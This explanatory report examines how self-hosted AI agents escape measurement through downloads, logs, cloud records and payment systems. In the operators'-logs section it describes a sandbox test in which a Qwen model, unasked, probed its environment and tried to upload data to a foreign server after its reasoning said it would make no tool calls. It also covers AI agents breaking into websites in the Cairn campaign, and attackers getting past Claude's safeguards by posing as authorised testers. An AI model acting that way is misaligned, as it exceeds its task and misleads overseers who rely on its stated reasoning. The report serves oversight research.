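Download counts cover many machines that scans miss, because an operator must get the model from somewhere. KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports more than three million downloads of that Alibaba model from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in its first two months. That does not necessarily mean there were three million users, or even three million copies in use.

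*Learning From the Best* (2026) notes that Hugging Face's download counter includes automatic requests from scripts and applications as well as downloads by people. A test program that downloads a fresh copy of a model every hour for 60 days adds 1,440 downloads. A large deployment, however, may count as one download, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026), because the operator can save the model and never return to the public site. A company running a model on 500 machines could therefore add less to the total than that one test program. The counter also excludes downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope, where some users get their models.

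Better data can remove some of the repeated downloads from the count. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal download records back to June 2020, with duplicates removed, and describes them as more precise than the public figures. These records still don't show what happens after a model is downloaded.

*The ATOM Report* nevertheless found that downloads correlated strongly with all the other usage data available. This is a good argument for using downloads to compare the popularity of models, as in Hugging Face's figure, cited in Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads in the year before March 2026. The correlation is a weaker argument for using downloads to estimate how much agents do, because two models could keep the same ranking while the number of runs per download doubled for both.

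Downloads of the inference server have the same problem. Cyera reports 100 million downloads of Ollama from Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-made containers. Dividing the 175,108 exposed hosts by that total doesn't give the exposed share of installations, since one machine may download the software many times and another may get its copy from a colleague's machine.

### Usage reports from local software

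Software makers can count installations more directly by having their programs send them reports, as vLLM does unless the operator turns the reports off. An installation with no internet connection can't send reports, and the reports that do arrive can't be used to tell agents from chatbots.

Mozilla.ai's voluntary reporting platform collects more relevant information because its any-llm software sits between a program and the inference server and can record an event for each request. According to *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, the platform can cover both local models and those from commercial providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It could therefore show when a participating user moved work from a commercial provider to a local model, which neither OpenRouter nor Anthropic can do.

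But the volunteers may be developers who like measuring things, and their habits may be very different from those of criminals or companies with strict privacy rules. More volunteers would make the averages more stable but wouldn't make the sample more representative.

### Operators' logs and the Qwen upload

The operator of a self-hosted agent can log the whole task, but many probably don't. LeakIX warns that Ollama does not log requests by default and recommends putting another program in front of it to log them.

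Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, showed how much such records can reveal. On 26 October 2026 it published an account of testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to the internet. For a task from CTI-REALM, Microsoft's benchmark for security agents, the model was supposed to write a rule for detecting a malicious script that someone downloads with curl, a file-transfer program, and then runs.

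Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, reports that the Qwen3.8 model inspected temporary files, the available programs and the network settings. It then issued a command to upload a fixed test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing, though nobody had asked for an upload. The model had written in its reasoning that it would make no tool calls, so a log containing only the reasoning would have been misleading. Cohere knew about the attempt because it had also recorded the commands.

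The sandbox blocked the upload. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) quotes Cohere as saying that on a developer's laptop with normal network access, the request "would have reached the foreign server before anyone ..."

Several researchers and developers thought that Cohere had made too much of this. The model may have learned the command from examples in its training, or it may have been simulating an attack to test its rule. The second explanation is not entirely convincing, because the rule concerned downloads and the command was an upload. The string contained none of the information the model had gathered. Franzen's publication, VentureBeat, checked the storage address after the announcement and found that it did not exist, though it might have existed during the test. Cohere also competes with Alibaba and published no comparable results for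 other models. It did release the record of the run and a script for reproducing it, so outsiders could examine the evidence.

The incident is useful here whatever the model's reason for the upload, because of how rare it was. Cohere observed the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and the model wrote a normal rule when Cohere repeated the prompt. Suppose the true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 and an operator makes 10,000 calls. The chance of even one upload attempt is

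1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%.

If 100 operators each made that many calls, their million calls would include about ten attempts, but around 90 of the operators would have none in their logs. A company hosting the same model for all of them would have the million calls in one place and a much better chance of noticing a pattern. Self-hosting operators could pool their records to similar effect, but they would first have to keep logs, look for the behaviour and agree to share what they found.

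Logs from exposed servers would also need cleaning, because an operator who reported every request as agent activity could be counting mostly scanners. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a paper with nearly the same title as Censys' article, describes four decoy Ollama servers that did no work for an owner but received 290,887 interactions in 84 days, or about 870 per server per day. Most were automated probes. Lenhard's *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (2026) describes other decoys that his fraud-detection company, Vectoral, ran for four weeks. Only about 6% of the 11,312 addresses that contacted them asked a model to generate anything.

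## The Cairn break-ins of autumn 2026: who could have seen them

An operator's log can record an agent's whole task, but outsiders rarely get to read one. In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, read several because hackers had left their agents' control panels open to the internet. The most active of these hackers wrote in Chinese and was attacking online shops. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, reports that between 25 September and the middle of October, the hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. They got into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the appliance company SharkNinja. The hacker wrote fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions, and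 the agents did almost everything else.

### What the open panels showed

The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source agent framework whose author says that harmful hacking was never its purpose. Snorre Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026) describes how it works. Each task is a project with a starting point and a goal. The agents post what they discover to a shared board and use it to decide what to do next. The operator can add hints and follows the work on a web page called the panel.

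Fagerland used Shodan and Censys to find agent control panels, most of which required a login. More than 20 open Cairn panels looked malicious, and 14 of them, with over 1,100 projects, probably belonged to the Chinese-speaking hacker.

Unlike the scans of Ollama servers, the Cairn panels showed the agents' work in detail, including the targets, their weaknesses and the passwords the agents had collected. Reuters could identify victims that NorForge had not named. Evidence about the models was much scarcer. *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that the researchers inferred from the names of Cairn's worker processes which models the hacker used.

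The panels also contained the agents' own reports of success, which could be wrong. NorForge checked some of them and found, for example, a working back door on the website of a large parts supplier. SharkNinja confirmed that the hacker had reached a site with product support information. Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged break-ins, and the engine maker Cummins was still investigating. Only a handful of the 100 or so companies had publicly confirmed break-ins.

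The widely reported cost of $50 per break-in is a rough estimate. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) explains that NorForge estimated that each project, successful or not, cost about $5 and that about 10% succeeded. That works out to $50 per success, or roughly $5,000 for a campaign with about 100 successes. NorForge had no record of how many tokens the agents used. It had better evidence of how long projects took, with successful ones averaging just under 23 hours.

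Researchers discovered several other campaigns that year through hackers' own servers. The security company Gambit recovered a server used in break-ins at 25 companies, in which the intruders stole at least 600,000 credit card records. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) reports that all four groups had left their AI infrastructure open. The evidence in Paganini's *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2026) came from a folder of 2,431 files that anyone could open. As a result, researchers know most about careless hackers. Fagerland saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the Cairn panels, but he assumed that state hackers would know how to secure theirs.

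### What other observation points could have held

Each attacked website could log the visits it received. A shop might have noticed a day of probing, but it could not see that the same agents were trying more than a thousand others. The company that hosted the panels could know which customer rented the servers and how much traffic they carried. If the hacker paid for tokens, a payment company may have recorded the amounts, but not what the tokens were for.

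A model provider could have read the tasks as fully as Fagerland did, starting about a week earlier, if the requests went through one. Its published totals would still have been unlikely to reveal the campaign. Suppose that all the requests went to a model called DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through its maker's API. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, gives these off-peak prices:

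| Type of token | Price per million | Tokens that $5,000 would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $0.60 | 8.3 billion |
| New input | $0.15 | 33 billion |
| Input that DeepSeek has recently processed and stored | $0.003 | 1.7 trillion |

Agents reread a lot of stored input, so the actual total would depend heavily on the mix of stored input and other tokens. Even 1.7 trillion tokens would be about 0.05% of the 3.13 quadrillion that OpenRouter counted in its latest year.

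A published description of what agents were doing might also have missed the campaign, because one hacker apparently ran it and a tool such as Clio leaves out clusters that come from too few accounts. A provider's own safety staff can lift that limit, so they would have had a better chance of spotting the campaign.

### Did the hacker run the model?

NorForge and Reuters did not establish that the hacker's agents were self-hosted. Reuters reported that the campaign appeared to use both DeepSeek and Claude Code, and Antipov says the DeepSeek model was V4.1 Flash.

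Users can connect Claude Code to models other than Claude. The security company GreyNoise found another attacker using OpenAI's equivalent program, Codex, with a DeepSeek model. If some of the Cairn agents used Claude and others used DeepSeek, no single provider could have seen the whole campaign. If Claude Code sent requests only to a DeepSeek model, Anthropic may have had no prompts to read, even though the agents used its product.

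DeepSeek's name doesn't settle the question either. V4.1 Flash is an open-weight model, but DeepSeek also sells access to it. The hacker could have reached a model in several ways:

| Where the requests went | Who could have read them |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own API | DeepSeek |
| Another company that hosts the DeepSeek model | That company |
| A copy on machines the hacker owned or rented | Only the hacker, ordinarily |
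| Claude for some agents, DeepSeek for the rest | Anthropic for some requests, and whoever ran the DeepSeek model for the rest |

The hacker seems more likely to have used an API than to have run the model on a home computer. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, which would take up about 276 gigabytes even at half a byte each, far more memory than an ordinary home computer has. The API is also cheap. However, the hacker could have rented large enough machines. The $5,000 estimate doesn't rule this out, because NorForge had no bills showing that anyone paid for tokens.

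If the hacker did use an API, self-hosting did not cause the gap in the public record. The company providing the API would have had the evidence, or at least the chance to log it, but either did not notice the campaign or did not share what it knew. Anthropic's account of recent abuse, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, before the campaign began. It also describes selected cases. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not publish broader figures on the scale of the misuse it detects, so readers cannot calculate a rate.

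Two programs from 2025 show the difference between hosted and local models. LameHug, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported, called an open-weight model on a company's servers. PromptLock, a ransomware prototype from New York University, called an open-weight model running locally. The company could have logged LameHug's requests, but PromptLock's would never have reached a provider. A count of attacks using open-weight models would include both programs, although only PromptLock shows what providers miss when models are self-hosted.

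### Resold access

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post about attacks by AI agents. The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and Cairn was one of six frameworks it named. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC linked the attackers' lower costs largely to such frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers."

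Open models may be hosted by a provider or self-hosted, so this description doesn't show how many of the attackers were invisible to every provider. Resellers create a different problem because they sell access to a provider's models and forward each customer's requests through their own accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and says AI labs there get around this by using commercial services that resell access. Unit 42, a security research group at Palo Alto Networks, describes an attacker who relied mainly on DeepSeek and reached Claude through such a service.

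Suppose a reseller has 200 equally active customers, one of whom is a hacker, and spreads everyone's requests evenly over 20 accounts. The provider can read every prompt. It may therefore count the hacker's requests correctly, but it will get several other things wrong:

- It will count 20 users instead of 200.
- If it estimates location from billing details, it will place all 200 wherever the reseller pays.
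- It will see the hacker's requests in all 20 accounts, where they make up 0.5% of the traffic. This could look like 20 people with the same unusual interest.

The hacker's requests could also meet Clio's minimum number of accounts, because they come from 20 accounts. If the provider closes those accounts, it also cuts off 199 other people, and the hacker can find another reseller. Resold use belongs to the seen share in the bias formula. The runs may be in the provider's totals, but tracing them leads to the reseller, not the hacker.

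Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also accused Chinese labs of secretly reselling Claude. The labs allegedly used thousands of fraudulent accounts to send their customers' prompts to Claude, then presented the answers as their own. If this is true, Anthropic recorded some people who thought they were using a Chinese model under someone else's account, and even a customer's complete log could list the wrong model.

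### How dangerous is the unseen part?

People disagree about how much harm goes unrecorded. Some argue that the unrecorded use is riskier because harmful users prefer models nobody monitors. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, suggests that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring, in which case Anthropic's misuse data probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing.

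DeepSeek models appear in many of the attacks described here, which fits this view, but attackers may have chosen them because they were cheap. A low price also attracts harmless users, so it doesn't necessarily make harm more common in unseen use than in seen use. A wish to avoid monitoring would be more likely to have that effect, because it gives harmful users more reason than others to leave monitored services.

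Many attackers still use monitored models. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned and linked to malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It also caught a group whose activity matched that of Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. So at least some very capable attackers were willing to use a monitored model. But Anthropic can only catch people who use Claude, so its cases are little help in estimating how many attackers went elsewhere.

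CrowdStrike's evidence is better in this respect, because its researchers found the four groups through their own servers. All four used mostly Claude models and some DeepSeek models. They got around the safeguards, often by presenting the work as authorised security testing, so they may have felt little need to avoid Claude. But four careless groups are too few to show which models attackers generally prefer.

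The Cairn campaign shows how much one person can add to the total. Its 1,100 projects in about three weeks come to roughly 50 a day. In the invented example used to explain the bias formula, 30 of the 300,000 daily runs by self-hosted agents were harmful. If this hacker had self-hosted and each project counted as one run, harmful runs would have risen to about 80 a day. The unseen rate would be very difficult to estimate from a small sample, because the estimate could depend on whether the sample included one such person.

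Those who are less worried point out that the strongest models are closed and that open ones trail them by months, though the size of the gap depends on the task. Lawfare, which publishes analysis of law and national security, describes an independent test of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model released about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and six weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Kimi was competitive with both on structured cybersecurity tasks but weaker at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. By September 2026, Franzen was reporting benchmarks on which V4.1 Flash beat Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Early outside evidence suggested V4.1 Flash offered better value for money, but not a clear lead in intelligence.

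Only one case in Anthropic's September misuse report involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, and that case concerned copying the model's abilities. This somewhat supports the idea that the strongest models are harder to misuse, though attackers did plenty of damage without them. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were new, and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Fagerland was more impressed. In one Cairn project, the agents found nothing wrong with a big company's main application, so they searched records for related systems and, after hours of trial and error, got in through a forgotten one.

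A lag of several months may delay the most advanced attacks, but it offers little protection against attacks that open models can already carry out. Developers also can't withdraw those models once people have downloaded them.

The NCSC says attacks by current agent frameworks are easy to detect, but warns that this may change if future ones are designed for stealth. The Cairn agents often spent most of a day probing a site before they got in, so many victims had time to notice, yet the hacker still appears to have breached more than 100 companies. Even if a website's operator detects and blocks an agent, they may not learn which model it uses, who runs it or how many other sites it is attacking.

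## Cloud compute: identifying customers who rent processors

If the Cairn hacker ran DeepSeek's model on rented machines, no model provider saw the requests, but a cloud company had the hacker's account, bill and payment method. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model. The identity checks could have helped investigators find the operator of a self-hosted agent, but the training reports would rarely have applied to such an operator.

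### The January 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that foreign hackers could rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones. Some rented through foreign resellers, which might not keep track of who their customers were.

The identity checks would apply to an account of any size that let a customer run software they chose, including a free trial. The cloud company would collect the customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to reach the account. It would verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreigner who controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Foreign resellers would have to run the same checks,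 and an American company would have 30 days to drop a reseller that didn't.

The training reports had a much narrower scope. A company would have to file one if it knew, or had reason to know, that a foreign customer could use its machines to train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The Department left the exact technical threshold to later rules. Executive Order 14110, which was behind this part of the proposal, used a figure of 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training run of that size would need tens of thousands of leading AI processors for about three months.

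### What happened to it

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The identity checks relied on a national emergency, which a notice from Trump (2025) continued for another year that March. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy from March 2025. The Department of Commerce does not appear to have finalised it since.

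The government has instead put conditions on chip exports. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires certain buyers to screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. Two months later, the Commerce Department withdrew a much broader draft that would have restricted AI chip exports to anywhere in the world without US approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

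The closest successor to the 2024 proposal took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in other countries. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the bureau had held since 2009 that its export rules did not apply to renting out computing power online.

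An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. Nvidia's H100 processor scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

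This threshold measures capacity, so unlike the training reports, it can cover a customer that only runs finished models. But a customer who rents a server with eight H100s reaches only about 1% of the threshold. Licence applications under the rule also don't show how many agents a customer runs.

Heim and colleagues describe a European rule that requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report figures such as energy use and total data traffic. These figures contain no information about individual customers. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies to assist the intelligence services when told to. The Chinese state may therefore be able to obtain cloud companies' records, but the public doesn't get any statistics from them.

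### What a cloud company can record

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do in preventing money laundering. The cloud companies would keep records, check customers' claims about what they were running and cut off customers who broke the rules. The researchers interviewed six cloud companies and read several providers' privacy policies to find out what information providers already recorded.

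| Information | Do cloud companies collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment card, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of processors, hours rented | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, usually with a loss of performance |
| How busy each processor and its memory are | Some do | Partly, usually with a loss of performance |
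| The customer's code and data | Not normally | – |

Cloud companies also meter the data that enters and leaves their networks.

Suppose two customers each rent an eight-processor server for 30 days and run the same open-weight model. One uses it for shopping agents and the other for agents that break into websites. The cloud company's records could show 5,760 processor-hours for each customer and similar power use.

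Traffic volume wouldn't help much either, because text takes up little space. At about four characters per token, the 92,500 tokens in the headphone job come to roughly 370 kilobytes, less than many photographs. The addresses that a machine contacts could be more revealing, since a person shopping would be unlikely to visit a thousand unrelated websites. But if the agent framework runs on the operator's laptop, the laptop visits the websites, and the rented machine just receives prompts and sends back text.

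The company also cannot count the agents, because one inference server can handle requests from a single agent or hundreds, and from people using a chat window at the same time.

### Telling training from inference

A cloud company has a better chance of telling whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one (inference). Training a very large model keeps thousands of processors steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to or from outside networks. Inference answers requests as they arrive, and its pattern of power use may also differ.

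Heim and colleagues review research in which computer scientists trained classifiers on measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on a cluster at MIT. The classifiers were 95% accurate at identifying which of ten model designs an AI job used. Real customers' jobs would probably be harder to classify, because researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves on a small range of hardware. Heim and colleagues also worry that a 5% error rate is too high if each mistake could lead a company to report an innocent customer to a regulator.

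Errors matter less if the purpose is to publish a total. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 rented machines, 2,000 of which run inference, and its classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of machine. It will label 1,900 of the inference machines correctly and 400 of the others wrongly, for a total of 2,300. If the company knows the error rate, it can correct the total:

true share = (labelled share − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = (0.23 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 20%.

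The company still doesn't know which of the 2,300 labels are wrong, but it now has the right total. This works only if it measured the error rate on machines like those of its real customers, and if the customers aren't disguising their work. The total also includes inference machines that run chatbots or translate documents.

### Confidential computing

Cloud companies generally promise not to look at customers' data without permission, unless they need to for maintenance or the law requires it. Confidential computing adds a technical barrier. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and hides the code and data inside it from the machine's owner. Nvidia's H100 and recent data-centre chips from Intel and AMD have this feature.

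The cloud company would still know who rented the machine, for how long, and which processors it had. But an investigator with a court order would find it much harder to read an agent's prompts by going to that company.

The same technology could also let customers reveal more about their work. A protected environment can issue a signed statement about what it is running, which a cloud company or regulator can verify without seeing anything else. Heim and colleagues suggest that a developer could use this to prove that it ran a particular safety test. If somebody built the software, an operator might also prove which agent framework it was running and how many tool calls the framework had made. Hackers would have no reason to volunteer this information, and Heim and colleagues caution that such techniques still need testing in everyday use.

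### Why training rules miss agents

A rule about large training runs would not identify the operator of a self-hosted agent, who downloads a model that someone else has already trained, perhaps in another country.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this. To process one token, a standard model needs about two operations for each parameter. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the headphone job would take roughly

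2 × 70 billion × 92,500 ≈ 1.3 × 10^16 operations.

An operator would have to run the job about 7.7 billion times to use 10^26 operations, and none of that work would be training.

Some operators train models a little further, for example to remove their safeguards. The 2024 proposal defined training broadly enough to include this, but such training takes very little computing power. Training involves about six operations per parameter per token, so training the same model on ten million tokens of new examples would take 4.2 × 10^18 operations, or about one 24-millionth of the 10^26 threshold. A reporting threshold low enough to include such a job would also include a very large number of ordinary research projects.

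### Which models need a rented machine

The amount of memory a model needs depends on its number of parameters and the number of bits used to store each one:

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits / 8.

Many open-weight models come in 16-bit versions. People often compress them to 4 bits, which makes them somewhat less accurate. The largest model below is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which the Cairn hacker may have used.

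| Model | At 4 bits | Suitable machine | At 16 bits | Suitable machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4 GB | Ordinary laptop | 16 GB | Laptop with 32 GB of memory |
| 70 billion parameters | 35 GB | Workstation, or a laptop with 64 GB | 140 GB | Server with two or more processors |
| V4.1 Flash, 552 billion parameters | 276 GB | Server with four or more processors | 1,104 GB | Two servers with eight processors each |

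The server figures are based on processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Some hardware has more, such as a desktop computer that Apple launched in 2025 with up to 512 gigabytes, which would be enough for the 4-bit version of V4.1 Flash.

Agents need memory for the conversation so far as well as for the model. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, stores 131,072 bytes for each token at its usual precision. The last request in the headphone job has 30,500 tokens, so it would need about 4 gigabytes, as much as the 4-bit model. Ten such agents using the model at once could need 40 gigabytes, so an operator with many agents may need a server even for a small model.

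Few individuals own a machine that can run the strongest open-weight models. People who want to use one without a model provider will probably rent processors, so cloud records would cover strong self-hosted agents better than weak ones. Large companies are an exception because they can buy their own servers. Small models can run on a laptop without leaving a record at a cloud company, although SentinelLABS found about a third of exposed Ollama servers on large cloud networks.

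This uneven coverage could be useful to a regulator who worries most about capable attackers, but it would seriously weaken an estimate of the total number of agents, because a large share of them may run on small models.

### Objections to identifying customers

Identity records could expose people who run their own models for privacy, even if nobody reads their prompts. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. They suggest that cloud companies keep the detailed records themselves and pass them on only when the law requires it or there are good grounds to suspect a violation. This would protect customers better when a regulator wants statistics than when it wants to check identities, because it can study totals without names. A small host would still need to leave out very small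 groups, as Clio does, because a total for one country might describe a single customer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is so wide partly because the bureau didn't know how many companies sold cloud services. It assumed 25 companies for the low estimate and 1,837 for the high one. The higher count includes every American telecommunications reseller, though the bureau thought most of them would not be affected. It estimated that each identity check would take an employee 20 minutes on average.

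The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business group, called such checks expensive, especially for small businesses, and ineffective against large-scale abuse. It wanted the government to promote good security practices instead. The proposal partly did this by offering exemptions to companies with approved programmes for preventing abuse. But the bureau refused to exempt small companies as a group, because attackers could then rent from them.

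Customers could also rent from foreign providers. The proposal did not treat American companies' foreign subsidiaries as US providers, and companies with no American connection would have had no duties. Heim and colleagues want countries to agree on common standards, as they have for money laundering, and suggest that the US and its allies could restrict chip exports to countries that refuse. This might work for customers training the largest models, since few companies can supply tens of thousands of processors. It would be much less effective for customers running agents, because a small host with a single eight-processor server can run V4.1 Flash.

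Resale and false identities also make customers hard to identify. A cloud company may know only the reseller, and a customer can present forged documents or divide the work among several accounts. Heim and colleagues argue that dividing a large training run is difficult. If a threshold is slightly above the computing power used for today's models, and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would have to spread the work over about ten companies, with a heavy loss of efficiency. Agents are easier to divide. An operator can run ten agents on ten clouds with almost no loss of efficiency if they work on separate tasks. The companies would count ten customers unless they compared their records.

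### What a cloud company could publish

Heim and colleagues think that anonymous totals of computing use could help governments follow trends in AI development. A cloud company could publish several kinds:

| Figure | What it covers | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and processor-hours, by type of processor | All rented machines | Whether they run AI |
| Estimated processor-hours spent on inference | Rented machines that run any AI model | How many agents there are and what they do |
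| Foreign customers whose identity the company could not verify, and accounts it refused to open | People and companies that applied for an account | What they wanted the machines for |
| Accounts closed after reports of attacks | Rented machines whose attacks somebody noticed and reported | Whether an agent or a person carried out the attack |

The 2024 proposal would have required companies to send the third kind of figure to the Commerce Department each year. The other kinds would need no new identity checks, but estimating inference would require some companies to monitor processors more closely than they do now.

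These figures could easily count the same use twice. Anthropic runs Claude on machines from Amazon and Google, so those companies' inference totals would include agents that already appear in Anthropic's telemetry. To avoid this, cloud companies would need to report model providers separately from other customers. They could do this for well-known firms, but might not be able to tell a start-up that sells access to an open-weight model from a company that runs the same model for its own agents.

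Even with that separation, the totals would leave out agents whose models run on a laptop or on their operator's own servers.

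## Payment systems: counting agents when they buy

Payment records could be used to count some of the self-hosted agents that usage telemetry and cloud records miss, because someone usually has to process the payment when an agent buys something.

Two kinds of payment system make agents' purchases easier to recognise. Visa and Mastercard have built schemes in which an agent identifies itself as an agent and pays with its owner's card. In May 2025, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402, a standard that lets software pay for a single web request in digital currency.

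### Buying headphones with a declared agent

Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. If the agent in the headphone job used it, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. Visa vets the agent and issues it a unique cryptographic key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*.
2. The agent visits the cheapest shop and uses the key to sign its request. It includes its intention to browse or buy, data about the customer it is acting for, and payment details.
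3. The shop checks the signature against the agent's public key. As Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains, a valid signature shows that the request came from an approved agent and that nobody altered it on the way.
4. The card network passes the payment to the owner's bank, which approves or declines it.

Mastercard's Agent Pay includes the agent's identity in the payment. The agent pays with an Agentic Token, a substitute for the card number that works only for that agent. Eco's *Mastercard Agent Pay explained* says the shop's payment processor handles the token like any other Mastercard token, while Mastercard's network matches it to both the card and the agent. The bank then checks that the purchase is within the limits its customer set. Maginative's *Mastercard Unveils Agent Pay to Let AI Agents Shop and Pay* reports that each transaction can be identified as an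 agent's, and Mastercard promises banks "enhanced visibility". Mastercard could therefore count agents' purchases without asking the shops.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds a way to verify that the user authorised a purchase. That could help settle disputes, but it would not add any purchases to the count.

### Buying data with x402

Suppose the agent also buys data on last month's headphone prices from a service that charges one cent. With x402, it would normally pay in USDC, a digital currency whose value follows the US dollar. The payment goes on a blockchain, a public ledger of transfers between numbered addresses.

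1. The agent requests the prices.
2. The data service replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", and states its price.
3. The agent's wallet, the software that controls its address, signs an authorisation for one cent. The agent repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation, posts the transfer to the ledger and pays the network's fee.
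5. The data service sends the prices.

The buyer needs only a wallet, not an account, according to Cloudflare's developer documentation. The ledger identifies the payer and payee only by their addresses, and it doesn't show what the agent bought. It also doesn't show whether the payment used x402. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), an x402 payment looks the same there as any other USDC transfer with this type of authorisation.

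| Who holds a record | Declared agent with a card | x402 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | The order and, with Visa's scheme, the agent's signature | The request and the paying address |
| Company that processes the payment | Card, shop and amount, plus the agent's identity with Agent Pay | Both addresses and the amount |
| Owner's bank | Customer's name, shop and amount | Nothing about this payment |
| The public | Nothing | Both addresses, amount and time |

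These records are the same wherever the model runs, so they can include purchases by self-hosted agents. But they can't be used to tell those purchases from others or to estimate u, the unseen share in the bias formula. Visa's scheme also covers only agents that Visa has approved, and people who build their own agents may not apply.

### How many x402 payments are real?

In December 2025, Visa reported that it and its partners had completed hundreds of transactions initiated by agents. x402's totals are much larger, and anyone can calculate them from the public ledgers. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analysis company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million payments on Base, a blockchain developed by Coinbase, by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% were for less than 10 cents. The article does not mention any attempt to remove artificial payments.

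Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136,708,672 payments on Base over 280 days. They selected USDC transfers that had the right type of authorisation and were posted by one of 30 known facilitators. To find out which payments were between independent parties, they traced where wallets got their money and where the recipients sent it, then grouped wallets that appeared to be linked.

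| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| **Fictitious:** a wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| **Internal:** payer and recipient belong to the same linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| **Unattributed:** the researchers found no link between payer and recipient | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of each other. In the largest internal group, a funder gave 337 wallets 40 or 50 USDC each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which sent 98% of the money back to the funder.

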